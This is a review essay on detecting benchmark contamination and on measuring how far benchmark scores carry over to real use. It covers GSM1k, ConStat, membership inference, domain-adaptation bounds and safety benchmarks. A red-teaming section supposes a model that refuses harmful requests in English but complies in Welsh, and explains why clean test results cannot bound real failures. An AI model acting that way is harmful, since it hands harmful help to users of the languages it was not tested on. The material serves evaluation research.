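If an item has 100 duplicates in a corpus, a search that covers a 1% sample and recognises 70% of duplicates would miss all of them about half the time. Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and found no MuSR duplicates. This is good evidence that such duplicates are uncommon, but the other 99% could still contain some.

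## How can contamination be told apart from an ordinary difference between datasets?

Most leading developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't search it for test items. The usual alternative is to write a new test that resembles the old one and give both to the model. A model that has learned the old items should do worse on the new ones. But a model will also do worse if the new test is longer, harder or about something else.

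Suppose a model solves 90% of short problems and 60% of long ones. If 80% of the old test's problems are short, the model scores 84% on it. If only 60% of the fresh test's problems are short, it scores 78% there, a six-point gap without any leaked problems. Now suppose 60% of the problems in both tests are short, but 27% of the old problems leaked and the model gets all of those right. It again scores 84% on the old test and 78% on the fresh one, so the two scores alone can't show whether the gap comes from leaked problems or from a difference in problem length.

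We can tell the two cases apart by comparing like with like:

| Cause of the gap | Short, old | Short, fresh | Long, old | Long, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different mix of problems | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Leaked items | 93% | 90% | 71% | 60% |

This only works for properties that someone has thought of and measured. A more ambitious approach is to build the fresh test to match the old one from the start.

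### The ImageNet precedent

Computer vision researchers tried this first. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs used to test image classifiers, and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection. They followed the original procedures closely. Accuracy on the new test sets fell by 11% to 14% for ImageNet and by 3% to 15% for CIFAR-10.

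Recht and colleagues were looking for a problem related to contamination. Developers had spent years keeping whichever classifiers did best on the same test images, which could favour classifiers suited to those images. Each extra point on the old test went with more than one extra point on the new test. If the classifiers had been selected for their fit to the old images, gains on the old test should have carried over poorly. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

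The researchers had tried to keep the new test from being harder than the old one. Human annotators judged whether each candidate image showed the object on its label. The share who said yes is the image's selection frequency, which predicts how easily a classifier will recognise the object. The new test matched the old one on this measure, so the remaining drop in accuracy was puzzling.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to the matching process. In their analogy, if you flip 10,000 fair coins ten times each, about ten will come up heads every time. Those ten look like two-headed coins, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip. Similarly, an image selected by eight of ten annotators may have a true selection frequency of 70% or 90%. The candidate images came from Flickr and were mostly worse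 than ImageNet's, so a high score was more often due to luck.

They also work through a simplified model of the selection. The new test should have ImageNet's distribution of selection frequencies, p₁, but the candidates have a different one, p_F. If n annotators look at each image, the matched set has the distribution

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_1+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_F$$

where α and β describe the spread of quality among the candidates. With α = β = 2 and ten annotators, 29% of the matched set still looks like the unfiltered candidates. With 40 annotators, 9% does.

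Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgments from 40 annotators per image. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, although the original measurements had put the new ones slightly ahead. After they corrected for the bias from matching the images on noisy measurements, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Matching any two tests on a noisy estimate of difficulty can introduce the same bias, which researchers can detect by measuring again after the selection.

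### GSM1k

The best-known matched replication for language models is GSM1k, which the data company Scale AI commissioned as a new counterpart to GSM8K. According to *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), people wrote its 1,250 problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a given number of steps to solve, so that the two tests would have a similar mix of short and long solutions. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers, so the researchers discarded some problems until the answer sizes matched too.

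They then checked the match. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked the odd one out 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two older models, whose training data predates GSM8K, also did about equally well on both sets.

These checks are only approximate. Only 14 people took the timed test, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.4 problems, or a tenth of what a typical person solved. The test would probably not detect it if GSM1k were several percent harder. One of the two older models, GPT-2, solved under 1% of the problems in either benchmark, so its scores could show almost no difference. The researchers also made only a rough estimate of the number of steps, by counting marked calculations in the written solutions. The ImageNet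 problem therefore remains possible, though the timed test gives no sign that GSM1k is harder.

The largest drop among 63 models was 8 points. (An early version of the paper reported drops of up to 13.) Most versions of Mistral's models and Microsoft's Phi models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the frontier models of early 2024 did about equally well on both. The researchers repeated the evaluation with a second prompt, whose worked examples did not come from GSM8K. The table shows the drop in points under each prompt, with negative numbers for models that did better on GSM1k.

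| Model | Standard prompt | Alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | −3.1 | 6.4 |

DeepSeek-Math scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76.0% with the alternative prompt. The scoring software marks a correct answer wrong if its format doesn't match the examples, so the first score probably has little to do with arithmetic. By the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, 17 models dropped significantly with the standard prompt and 12 with the alternative, but only five did with both. The paper describes its p-values as two-tailed, but they match a one-tailed test, so they are half as large as they should be. Because the results for individual models depend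 so much on the prompt, the pattern across a family of models is better evidence than any single model's gap.

Even a real gap need not come from leaked questions. If leaks caused the gaps, the models with the largest gaps should assign the highest probability to GSM8K's text. Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per character that each model assigns to the GSM8K questions, and found a modest rank correlation of 0.36 with the gap, with some striking exceptions. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although they assigned the questions high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training data. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but a fairly low log-probability. Its developers had trained it with rewards for individual steps of a solution, which may have taught it how GSM8K problems work without exposing it to the questions. Developers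 can also raise a model's score on a benchmark by training on similar problems or by keeping the version of the model that scores best on it.

GSM1k could help detect contamination because Zhang and colleagues kept it private, though they committed to publishing it by the end of 2025 at the latest. Scale AI's *gsm1k* dataset is now public on Hugging Face, so newer models may have trained on both GSM1k and GSM8K, and equal scores on the two would no longer be good evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

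### Larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic

An easier way to make a fresh test is to change the details of the old one. Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generating 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, found that scores consistently dropped, and argued that the models were not really reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models. Their main objection is that the 5,000 questions are not independent, because they come from only 100 templates. If one template happens to suit a model, all 50 versions of it may raise the model's score. They fitted a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty, and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates. Only eight of the 20 models then showed a statistically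 significant drop.

They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two sets of integers was 0.12, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. To control for this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. A question about 6 boxes of 24 pencils scores 2.2, and the same question about 60 boxes of 240 pencils scores 4.2. Once the statistical model included this sum, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight. When the prompt asked for Python code, so that a computer did the arithmetic, larger numbers no longer predicted errors.

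Four of 20 models is a much weaker result than a consistent decline, but the other 16 could still be contaminated. With only 100 original questions, a score of 80% can have a standard error of up to 4 points, so a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected. The evidence on both sides of the dispute also comes from models that are now old, and Długosz and colleagues used none with more than 30 billion parameters.

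### Correcting for difficulty with ConStat

Researchers who can't match a fresh test perfectly to the original can instead measure how much harder it is and allow for the difference. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) do this in *ConStat* with a set of reference models. They criticise GSM1k because slight differences between it and GSM8K could explain part of the gaps in scores, and a significance test on the raw gap can't rule that out.

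ConStat gives both tests to about 20 reference models and ranks their scores on each. It then pairs the best score on the fresh test with the best on the old one, the second-best with the second-best, and so on, and fits a smooth curve H through the pairs. For a model that scores s_fresh and s_old, the estimated contamination is

$$\delta = s_{\text{old}} - H(s_{\text{fresh}})$$

In the paper's illustration, a model gets 60% on the fresh test and 72% on the old test, which is harder. Reference models that do as well on the fresh test get only about 37% on the old one. The raw gap between the model's two scores is 12 points, while δ, the gap between its actual and expected scores on the old test, is 35 points. To see whether δ could be due to chance, ConStat recalculates it many times with random resamples of both the questions and the reference models.

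The meaning of δ depends on which fresh test is used. If the test consists of reworded versions of the old questions, a large δ suggests that the model memorised their wording. A test made of new questions of the same kind also detects models that learned the old questions well enough to answer reworded versions. Dekoninck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write both types of test. Their third option is a different benchmark for the same skill.

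To test ConStat, the researchers fine-tuned models on benchmark questions or paraphrases of them, and analysed 61 of these contaminated models. With new questions as the fresh test, ConStat detected 98% of them, while the best older method detected 71%. Its estimates of the effects of contamination also closely followed the true effects (r² = 0.94), which the researchers knew because they had trained the models on only half of each benchmark. But all 61 models were contaminated, so the 98% doesn't measure how often ConStat raises false alarms.

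The third option, using another benchmark as the comparison, can produce false alarms. Phi-2 had a δ of 36 points on GSM8K when MathQA was the comparison, but its drop on GSM1k was only 6.3 points. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the large δ comes from the difference in format, since a model can write out its reasoning on GSM8K but must choose between options immediately on MathQA.

ConStat assumes that the difference in difficulty between the two tests is the same for all models of similar ability. In the opening example, suppose the reference models lose three points on the fresh test because it has more long problems, while our model, which is unusually bad at long problems, loses six. ConStat would report three points of contamination even though nothing leaked.

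Closely related comparisons can give different results. ConStat estimates that contamination added 8.3 points to Mistral-7B's GSM8K score of 39.0%, but on GSM1k the same model dropped only 2.7 points with the standard prompt and 1.1 with the other prompt. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new questions for ConStat, while people wrote those for GSM1k. ConStat's estimate, δ, is also relative to other models, while the GSM1k gap is not. ConStat's estimate may still be right, but it should be quoted together with the GSM1k results.

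Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as a score that doesn't generalise, regardless of what the training data contains. For the murder mysteries in MuSR, training on duplicates of some items raised accuracy just as much on the others. New mysteries from the same generator would show no gap, so their test, ConStat, could detect the inflation only by using a different benchmark, and that comparison is the hardest to interpret.

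### Membership inference

Membership inference needs no second score. It tries to guess from a model's outputs whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest version uses the model's average loss on the text:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p(x_k \mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$$

where x₁, …, x_n are the text's tokens. Training lowers the loss on the texts in the training data, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model has seen the text. However, a nursery rhyme or a line of boilerplate will have a low loss anyway. More elaborate attacks adjust for how predictable the text is, or look only at its least probable tokens.

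Researchers test a membership inference attack on texts they know or believe were in the training data (members) and others that were not (non-members). A common summary of the results is the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. Another summary is the share of members the attack identifies when it wrongly flags only 1% or 5% of non-members.

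It is hard to find non-members, meaning texts known to be absent from a model's training data. WikiMIA, a popular test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to tell the two groups apart without using a language model. They extracted the dates from each text and guessed "member" if none was later than 2022. This identified 52.3% of the members at a 5% false alarm rate, while the best published attack identified 43.2%. A simple classifier that counted words identified 94.7%.

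They beat the best published results in the same way on all eight test sets they tried, five of which appear below.

| Test set | Measure | Best attack | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members found at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
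| arXiv papers, adjacent months | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The margins in the last two rows are tiny. On BookMIA, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.803, below the attack's, when no author appeared in both its training and test texts. The classifiers also learned from labeled examples of members and non-members, which many attacks don't get. Even so, the high published scores can't show that an attack has found any trace of the text in the model, because classifiers can separate members from non-members so well using the text alone.

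Attempts to match members and non-members afterwards often failed. One group of researchers had chosen Project Gutenberg books with similar original publication dates, but Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, could still separate the two groups almost perfectly by counting words. This was partly because the site had changed the standard text at the start and end of its books. After the first and last tenth of each book were removed, the AUC was still 0.889, partly because the books added later used less old-fashioned spelling and fewer racial slurs.

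The reliable solution is to split one collection at random before training. The Pile, Pythia's training data, has such a split. On seven of its subsets, the word-counting classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected for a random split. Meeus and colleagues then removed near-copies of the training texts from the split and ran nine attacks on Pythia-6.9B, none of which did significantly better than guessing.

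Non-members often share phrases with members, but removing the ones that overlap can spoil even a random split, because the texts that remain are unusual. When researchers removed every non-member with more than 20% of its seven-word sequences in the training data, the classifier's AUC rose from 0.48 to 0.78 on medical papers and from 0.51 to 0.86 on computer code.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) gives two possible reasons for the weak results of these attacks. A model trained on each text only once, among billions of others, may retain little trace of it, and members and non-members may be too similar for the distinction to mean much. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) cites a theoretical result that membership inference accuracy falls to chance as the training set grows. Benchmark items could be an exception if they appear many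 times in the training data.

A benchmark and its fresh replacement nearly always differ in date, so they have the same problem as WikiMIA. It makes sense to run a classifier two-sample test on the text alone before interpreting a difference in loss between them. If the classifier can tell the two benchmarks apart, the difference in loss may reflect their wording rather than contamination. Accuracy near 50% is necessary for a match but doesn't prove one. The classifier would also be a stricter check on GSM1k than asking people to find the odd one out.

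### Dataset inference

A signal too weak to show whether a model trained on one text may still be detectable when averaged over thousands. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini et al., 2024) uses this to test whether a model trained on a whole dataset. In its example, a writer suspects that a company trained a model on their books, and a trusted third party examines the model's token probabilities. The method combines many membership scores and checks whether the suspect texts score differently from comparable texts that the model can't have seen.

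Suppose that training shifts a text's score by d standard deviations. With n texts on each side, the difference between the averages, measured in standard errors, is about

$$z = d\sqrt{n/2}$$

With d = 0.05, an attack on a single text has an AUC of 0.51, barely better than chance. Comparing 10,000 texts on each side gives a z of 3.5, a clear difference, but with 1,000 on each side, a more typical benchmark size, z is only 1.1.

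The two sets must come from the same distribution. If the comparison texts are slightly newer or more formal, and this alone shifts their scores by 0.05 standard deviations, the same formula again gives a z of 3.5. Adding more texts makes the false result look more certain. A writer could compare published chapters with unpublished drafts, but editing may have changed the wording. Benchmark makers are in a better position because they can divide their items at random, publish one part and keep the other private. AILuminate's practice and official sets meet this condition.

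Many companies no longer reveal token probabilities, so two methods from 2025 use only the generated text. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* reports success except when the developer trained on fewer than half of the suspect samples. This limit may be acceptable in a copyright dispute, but it is serious for benchmarks, because most of the contamination rates that Xu and colleagues found in web corpora were below half. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the model on one part of the suspect dataset and checks how its answers change on the rest. The answers change more if the dataset was in the original training data, but to judge whether a change is large, one still needs to know how large it would be for similar text that the model had not seen.

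### Embeddings before and after fine-tuning

*How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?* (2025) also fine-tunes the model, but uses embeddings instead of answers. To compute its Kernel Divergence Score, it embeds every benchmark item with the model under test and uses a kernel, as in MMD, to measure the similarity of each pair of items. It then fine-tunes the model on the benchmark and measures the similarities again. The idea is that fine-tuning should barely change the embeddings of items the model was already trained on, because it has little left to learn from them, so a small change in the similarities counts as evidence of contamination.

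By the paper's criteria, such a score should rise steadily with the share of contaminated items and give similar results when the procedure is repeated. Across five runs, the score's average deviation from the mean was 18.2%. For a simpler score based on perplexity, it was 18.8%, so the more elaborate method is hardly more consistent.

A large change can also have other causes. Fine-tuning on a benchmark in an unusual format may change the embeddings a lot because the model learns the format. Fine-tuning on one written in ordinary prose may change them little, even if the model has never seen any of the items. The score is therefore easier to interpret when it is used to compare random halves of one benchmark than when it is used to rank different benchmarks by contamination.

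The two fine-tuning methods make nearly opposite assumptions. *Hey, That's My Data!* assumes that fine-tuning on familiar data produces a larger change than fine-tuning on unfamiliar data, while the Kernel Divergence Score assumes that it produces a smaller one. Both could be right, since the first method measures answers to items outside the fine-tuning set and the second measures embeddings of the items inside it. Running both on a model with a known random split, such as Pythia, would be a good way to test this.

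## Does a benchmark's distance from real use show how well its scores carry over?

A benchmark with no leaked items can still mislead if real prompts differ from its items. Companies can often collect their users' prompts but rarely have correct answers to them, so the distance between those prompts and the benchmark's items would be useful if it predicted how much a model's score would change. Some of the theory on this question comes from domain adaptation, which studies models trained on one kind of data and used on another.

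### The Ben-David bound

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) proves a limit on how much worse a classifier can do on new data. The limit applies to tasks with two possible answers. In the paper's example, a spam filter trained on existing users' email has to work for a new user, who receives a different mix of email.

Let ε_Q(h) be the error rate of a classifier h on the benchmark and ε_P(h) its error rate in real use. For every h in a chosen class of classifiers,

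$$\varepsilon_P(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_Q(h)+\tfrac12\,d(Q,P)+\lambda$$

The middle term, ½d, measures how different the inputs are. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some share of the items, and ½d is the most that this share can differ between the benchmark and real use. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of benchmark error rate and real-use error rate that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

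If a classifier gets 10% of the benchmark wrong, ½d is 0.10 and λ is 0.04, its error rate in real use is at most 24%. It could also be lower than 10%, because real prompts may be easier than the benchmark, so a large distance doesn't mean the score will fall.

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier with the lowest combined error. In real use, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is also wrong. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher in real use than on the benchmark, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding ½d to these error rates gives the bound.

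Estimating d requires only texts, not answers. It amounts to a classifier two-sample test in which the classifier is flexible enough to mark the items on which two members of the class disagree. If the best such classifier tells benchmark items from real prompts with accuracy a, then ½d is 2a − 1. An accuracy of 55% adds 10 points to the limit on the error rate, and 75% adds 50. Mehri and colleagues used a simple classifier to tell real users from simulated ones, and it was right at least 91% of the time. An accuracy that high would add at least 82 points.

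The full theorem also includes an allowance for sampling error, which is very large for text. For linear classifiers on embeddings of 384 numbers, it is about 9.7 with 1,000 texts on each side, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take more than 20 million texts on each side. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what matters than for calculating a limit on a real model's error.

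### The term that texts cannot reveal

λ depends on the correct answers in real use, so a log of prompts is not enough to calculate it. Take the earlier example of two history quizzes, one about the present and one about 1935. Suppose they consist of identical yes-or-no questions, 30% of which have opposite answers in the two years. The inputs are the same, so d is zero. But any classifier that sees only the questions must get each of that 30% wrong on one quiz or the other, so λ is at least 0.30. A classifier with a 5% error rate on one quiz would have an error rate between 25% and 35% on the other.

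*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise notes that a model may fail to adapt even when the divergence between inputs is zero. In the spam example, λ is small if people broadly agree on what counts as spam. If one user reads shop newsletters and another reports them as spam, no single filter can suit both, even if their inboxes look very similar.

Estimating λ requires correct answers for a sample of real prompts, but anyone who has those answers can score the model on the sample directly and doesn't need the bound. Without them, any argument that λ is small has to rely on knowledge of the task. That argument is easier to make for arithmetic, where the correct answer is the same for every user, than for summarizing contracts, where a good summary depends on who will read it.

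The theory also assumes two possible answers and a simple count of errors. Ben-David and colleagues note that other ways of measuring error lead to different bounds, so we can't apply this bound directly to chatbot answers scored out of ten.

### Clean results and failures elsewhere

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a related argument about red-teaming, a safety test in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. If a model produces no harmful output on a large sample of prompts from Q, its failure rate under Q is probably low. But this result puts no limit on its failure rate under P unless some assumption links the two distributions.

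Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in English and complies with every one in Welsh. It will get a perfect score on an English-only benchmark of any size. Its failure rate in real use will equal the share of harmful requests written in Welsh, which could be anything from zero to 100%.

One possible linking assumption is that no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in real use (P) as in the benchmark (Q). The failure rate under P is then at most c times the rate under Q. If a model has no failures on 520 benchmark prompts, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.57% under Q, and so 5.7% under P if c = 10. No finite c satisfies this assumption in the Welsh example.

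Ben-David and colleagues assume instead that a limited class of classifiers can describe the pattern of errors. They note that without such a restriction, one can't accurately estimate the divergence between arbitrary distributions from samples. Neither assumption is easy to check with a prompt log, since an attack that nobody has tried will be missing from both the log and the benchmark.

### AdvBench and HarmBench against ordinary chats

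Kaur also measured how far two widely used safety benchmarks, AdvBench (520 harmful requests) and HarmBench (400), are from real prompts. The reference corpus was 9,089 opening messages drawn at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M after duplicates were removed. Kaur represented each text both by weighted word counts (TF-IDF) and by embeddings from the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

| Pairs of texts | TF-IDF | Embeddings |
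|---|---|---|
| Two benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| A benchmark prompt and a real query | 0.057 | 0.055 |
| Two real queries | not reported | not reported |

Benchmark prompts were therefore 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to real queries. This ratio is hard to interpret without the missing row, because the benchmarks could be narrow, in a different place from real queries, or both. The cosine between the two centroids would help distinguish these cases, and we can calculate it for any assumed similarity among real queries. The next table uses the embedding results to do this for three assumed values.

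| Assumed similarity of two real queries | Cosine between centroids | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.89 | A narrow benchmark close to the centre of a very varied log |
| 0.055 | 0.54 | Real queries are as similar to benchmark prompts as to one another |
| 0.19 | 0.29 | Two equally tight groups in different places |

The lower values seem more plausible. With a related encoder, Liu and Shu's random pairs had an average similarity of only 0.11 for Reddit and 0.02 for Stack Exchange. Chatbot users also ask about almost everything, so a similarity of 0.055 to real queries may be about what any text would have. If so, the ratio mostly shows that the benchmarks are narrow, as expected of collections of harmful requests.

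Kaur also used MMD and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages the Wasserstein distance over many one-dimensional projections of the embeddings. Both measures do take the spread of the real queries into account. The benchmarks were between 0.014 and 0.020 from the real queries, and between 0.014 and 0.022 from each other. Kaur gives no distance between two random halves of the real queries, so it is unclear whether 0.014 is a large distance. The figures also seem to conflict with Kaur's description of the two benchmarks as partially redundant, since the benchmarks are about as far from each other as from the real queries.

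Kaur cautions that the reference corpus, LMSYS-Chat-1M, mostly represents ordinary use, while AdvBench and HarmBench are meant to represent people trying to cause harm. A benchmark could be far from ordinary chat but very close to real attacks, as its designers would want. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

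### Subjects and tasks

*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) includes the kind of baseline that Kaur's comparison lacks. It compares climate questions collected from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and a French service called ClimateQ&A with ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. A language model labelled every question by topic, what the person wanted and the form of answer expected.

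The three sets of real questions had similar mixes of topics, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.98 between their topic shares. In the benchmark, atmospheric science had a share about 63 percentage points larger than among real questions, while climate policy and the energy transition were almost absent. About 60% of the benchmark was fact lookup, roughly 40 percentage points more than in real use. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing, and they needed paragraphs or lists, whereas the benchmark called for a short phrase or a choice between options.

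Reweighting the benchmark's topics would correct only part of the mismatch, because the differences in purpose and form remained when Liu, Xie and Jiang looked at atmospheric science alone. But ClimaQA tests graduate-level climate science, so some of the mismatch follows from what it is meant to test. Liu, Xie and Jiang did not score any model on the real questions, so we don't know whether models would do better, worse or about the same on them.

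Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, made a similar comparison for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. They matched tasks from 43 benchmarks to O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Most of the tasks belonged to computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the tasks and legal work 0.3%, although people do 88% of management work and 70% of legal work digitally.

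More tasks didn't necessarily mean wider coverage. WebShop's 12,251 shopping tasks covered 8.7% of the database's categories of work, which corresponds to two of its 23 job families. GDPval covered 47.8%, or 11 job families, with only 220 tasks. (For large benchmarks, Wang and colleagues analysed a sample, and stopped adding tasks when coverage had almost stopped growing.)

The comparison also depends on using employment as P. If most people who use agents today want help with programming, the benchmarks may match current requests well but would still be a poor guide to how an agent would perform in a law office. Like the climate study, this one measures a mismatch in content, not its effect on scores.

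### Prompts from other months, users and places

Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured both distance and performance with a framework they call LENS. They divided 479,000 English opening prompts from WildChat by time, type of user and place. The user groups reflected how early people started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day. The places included California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

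They fine-tuned three base models on prompts from one part of the data and the replies OpenAI's models had originally given. This produced 81 models, which they tested on prompts from other parts in 192 combinations of training and test data. In each test, they compared the model's answers with those of an "oracle", a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on data that included the part being tested, but not the test prompts themselves. GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

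| What changed | MAUVE | Δ-score | Losses to the oracle | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | 0.50 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

User groups were the closest to one another, yet models lost about twice as often when the user group changed as when time passed. They lost almost as often as when the place changed, although the MAUVE score was 0.61 for user groups and 0.05 for places. The Δ-score and measures of shared word sequences and perplexity also put user groups closest and places furthest apart. By perplexity, user groups were slightly closer than random samples.

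Part of the explanation is that the oracle had a smaller advantage in the tests over time. For a test on month 5, the oracle trained on a sample from months 0 to 5, and its opponent might have trained on months 0 to 2. Half of the oracle's training prompts would then come from the same months as its opponent's, and only a sixth from month 5. Averaged across all pairs of months, half come from the opponent's months and about 13% from the test month. In the tests of user groups and places, the oracle trained entirely on the group or place being tested, and its opponent had no data from it. MAUVE compares the opponent's training prompts with the test prompts, so the oracle's training data doesn't affect the MAUVE score.

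The oracle's lead, its wins minus its losses, was 7 points over time and 85 points between user groups. We can roughly estimate how much of this difference comes from the share of the oracle's training data drawn from the tested part, which was 13% in the comparison over time. If the lead grew in proportion to that share, raising it to 100% would increase the lead to about 54 points, which would account for 60% of the difference. If the lead instead grew in proportion to the share of training data not drawn from the opponent's months, it would reach only about 15 points. Training the oracle on the test month alone would show how much the lead actually grows.

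Looking at one pair of places avoids relying on the averages. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average over time, but the model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California prompts.

The losses also call for some caution, because two copies of one base model, trained on prompts from the same chat service, would not usually differ so much that one wins only 1% or 2% of comparisons. The study has no control that measures how often a model loses to an oracle when both train on random samples of the same prompts. The oracles may also have trained on close variants of the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact repeats, but they found that heavy users often sent many versions of one template.

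The same problem could affect the comparison between places, where a few prolific users may account for much of what looks like a regional difference. For example, two of the sample prompts from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about American college sports, and two from Massachusetts ask for "vividly detailed" stories. A company whose new customers differ from its old customers and from one another might see a smaller effect.

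A loss rate also doesn't measure how much worse the answers were, since a model that was slightly worse every time would lose 100% of comparisons. The 73% average loss that Seegmiller and Preum report is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73% fall in quality.

Distance was more informative within each kind of change. Both the distance and the loss rate tended to rise as the gap between training and test months grew, and the pair of Tokyo and California had an unusually small distance and a lower loss rate than most pairs of places. But the measured distance also depended on the encoder. For changes over time, the Δ-score was 0.50 with Llama3-8B's embeddings, which indicates almost no shift, and 0.40 with Qwen2.5-14B's, even though the two models' loss rates were nearly equal, at 44% and 45%.

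### Holding out whole datasets

Another way to find out how well a score carries over is to test on a source that played no part in training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) did this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. The 18 datasets included AdvBench, HarmBench, a collection of company emails and several sets of ordinary instructions.

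Fomin trained a classifier to distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, its AUC was 0.997 on new test items from the same sources as its training data, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the others. The chance of ranking a benign prompt above a malicious one therefore rose from 0.3% to 8.8%. Across four language models, holding out datasets lowered the AUC by 0.080 to 0.165 compared with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the sources.

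The fall varied greatly between datasets, as the accuracy figures show. (The items in the two columns are not identical.)

| Dataset | Other items from it in training | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |

The first column predicts the second poorly. The classifier was nearly perfect on mosscap and slightly less accurate on safeguard, but it lost 20 points on mosscap and about one point on safeguard.

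Some of the high scores may come from recognising the source of a prompt. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so for these eleven the source determines the correct label. A separate classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time. But source recognition isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

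The differences between datasets are also hard to remove without losing something useful. When Fomin deleted the 16 activation directions that best identified the dataset, accuracy on held-out datasets fell by another 1.75 points, while deleting random directions had almost no effect. Some of what distinguishes the datasets apparently also distinguishes malicious prompts from benign ones.

AdvBench and HarmBench show the limits of distance. Fomin found that they cluster tightly in activation space, but in Kaur's comparison they were about as far from each other as from ordinary chat. So whether two benchmarks are close can depend on how they are represented. Their closeness did matter, since holding out both cut average detection from 71.1% to 44.6%. Yet when each was held out alone, the classifier detected 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench. A symmetric measure such as cosine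 similarity gives one number for the pair, so it can't predict this difference.

Holding out datasets has a similar reference problem. Fomin notes that the result may be too optimistic if the datasets were built in the same way, and could err in either direction if they don't resemble real traffic. The experiment also tested classifiers trained on the benchmark data. A general chatbot that has never trained on a benchmark hasn't learned such shortcuts from it, so its score won't necessarily fall by a similar amount.

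### Scores and rankings

Many people use benchmarks only to decide which model is better. If a change of prompts lowers every model's score by ten points, the ranking carries over even though the scores don't. In the ImageNet replication, accuracy fell on the new images, but classifiers that did better on the original images still tended to do better on the new ones.

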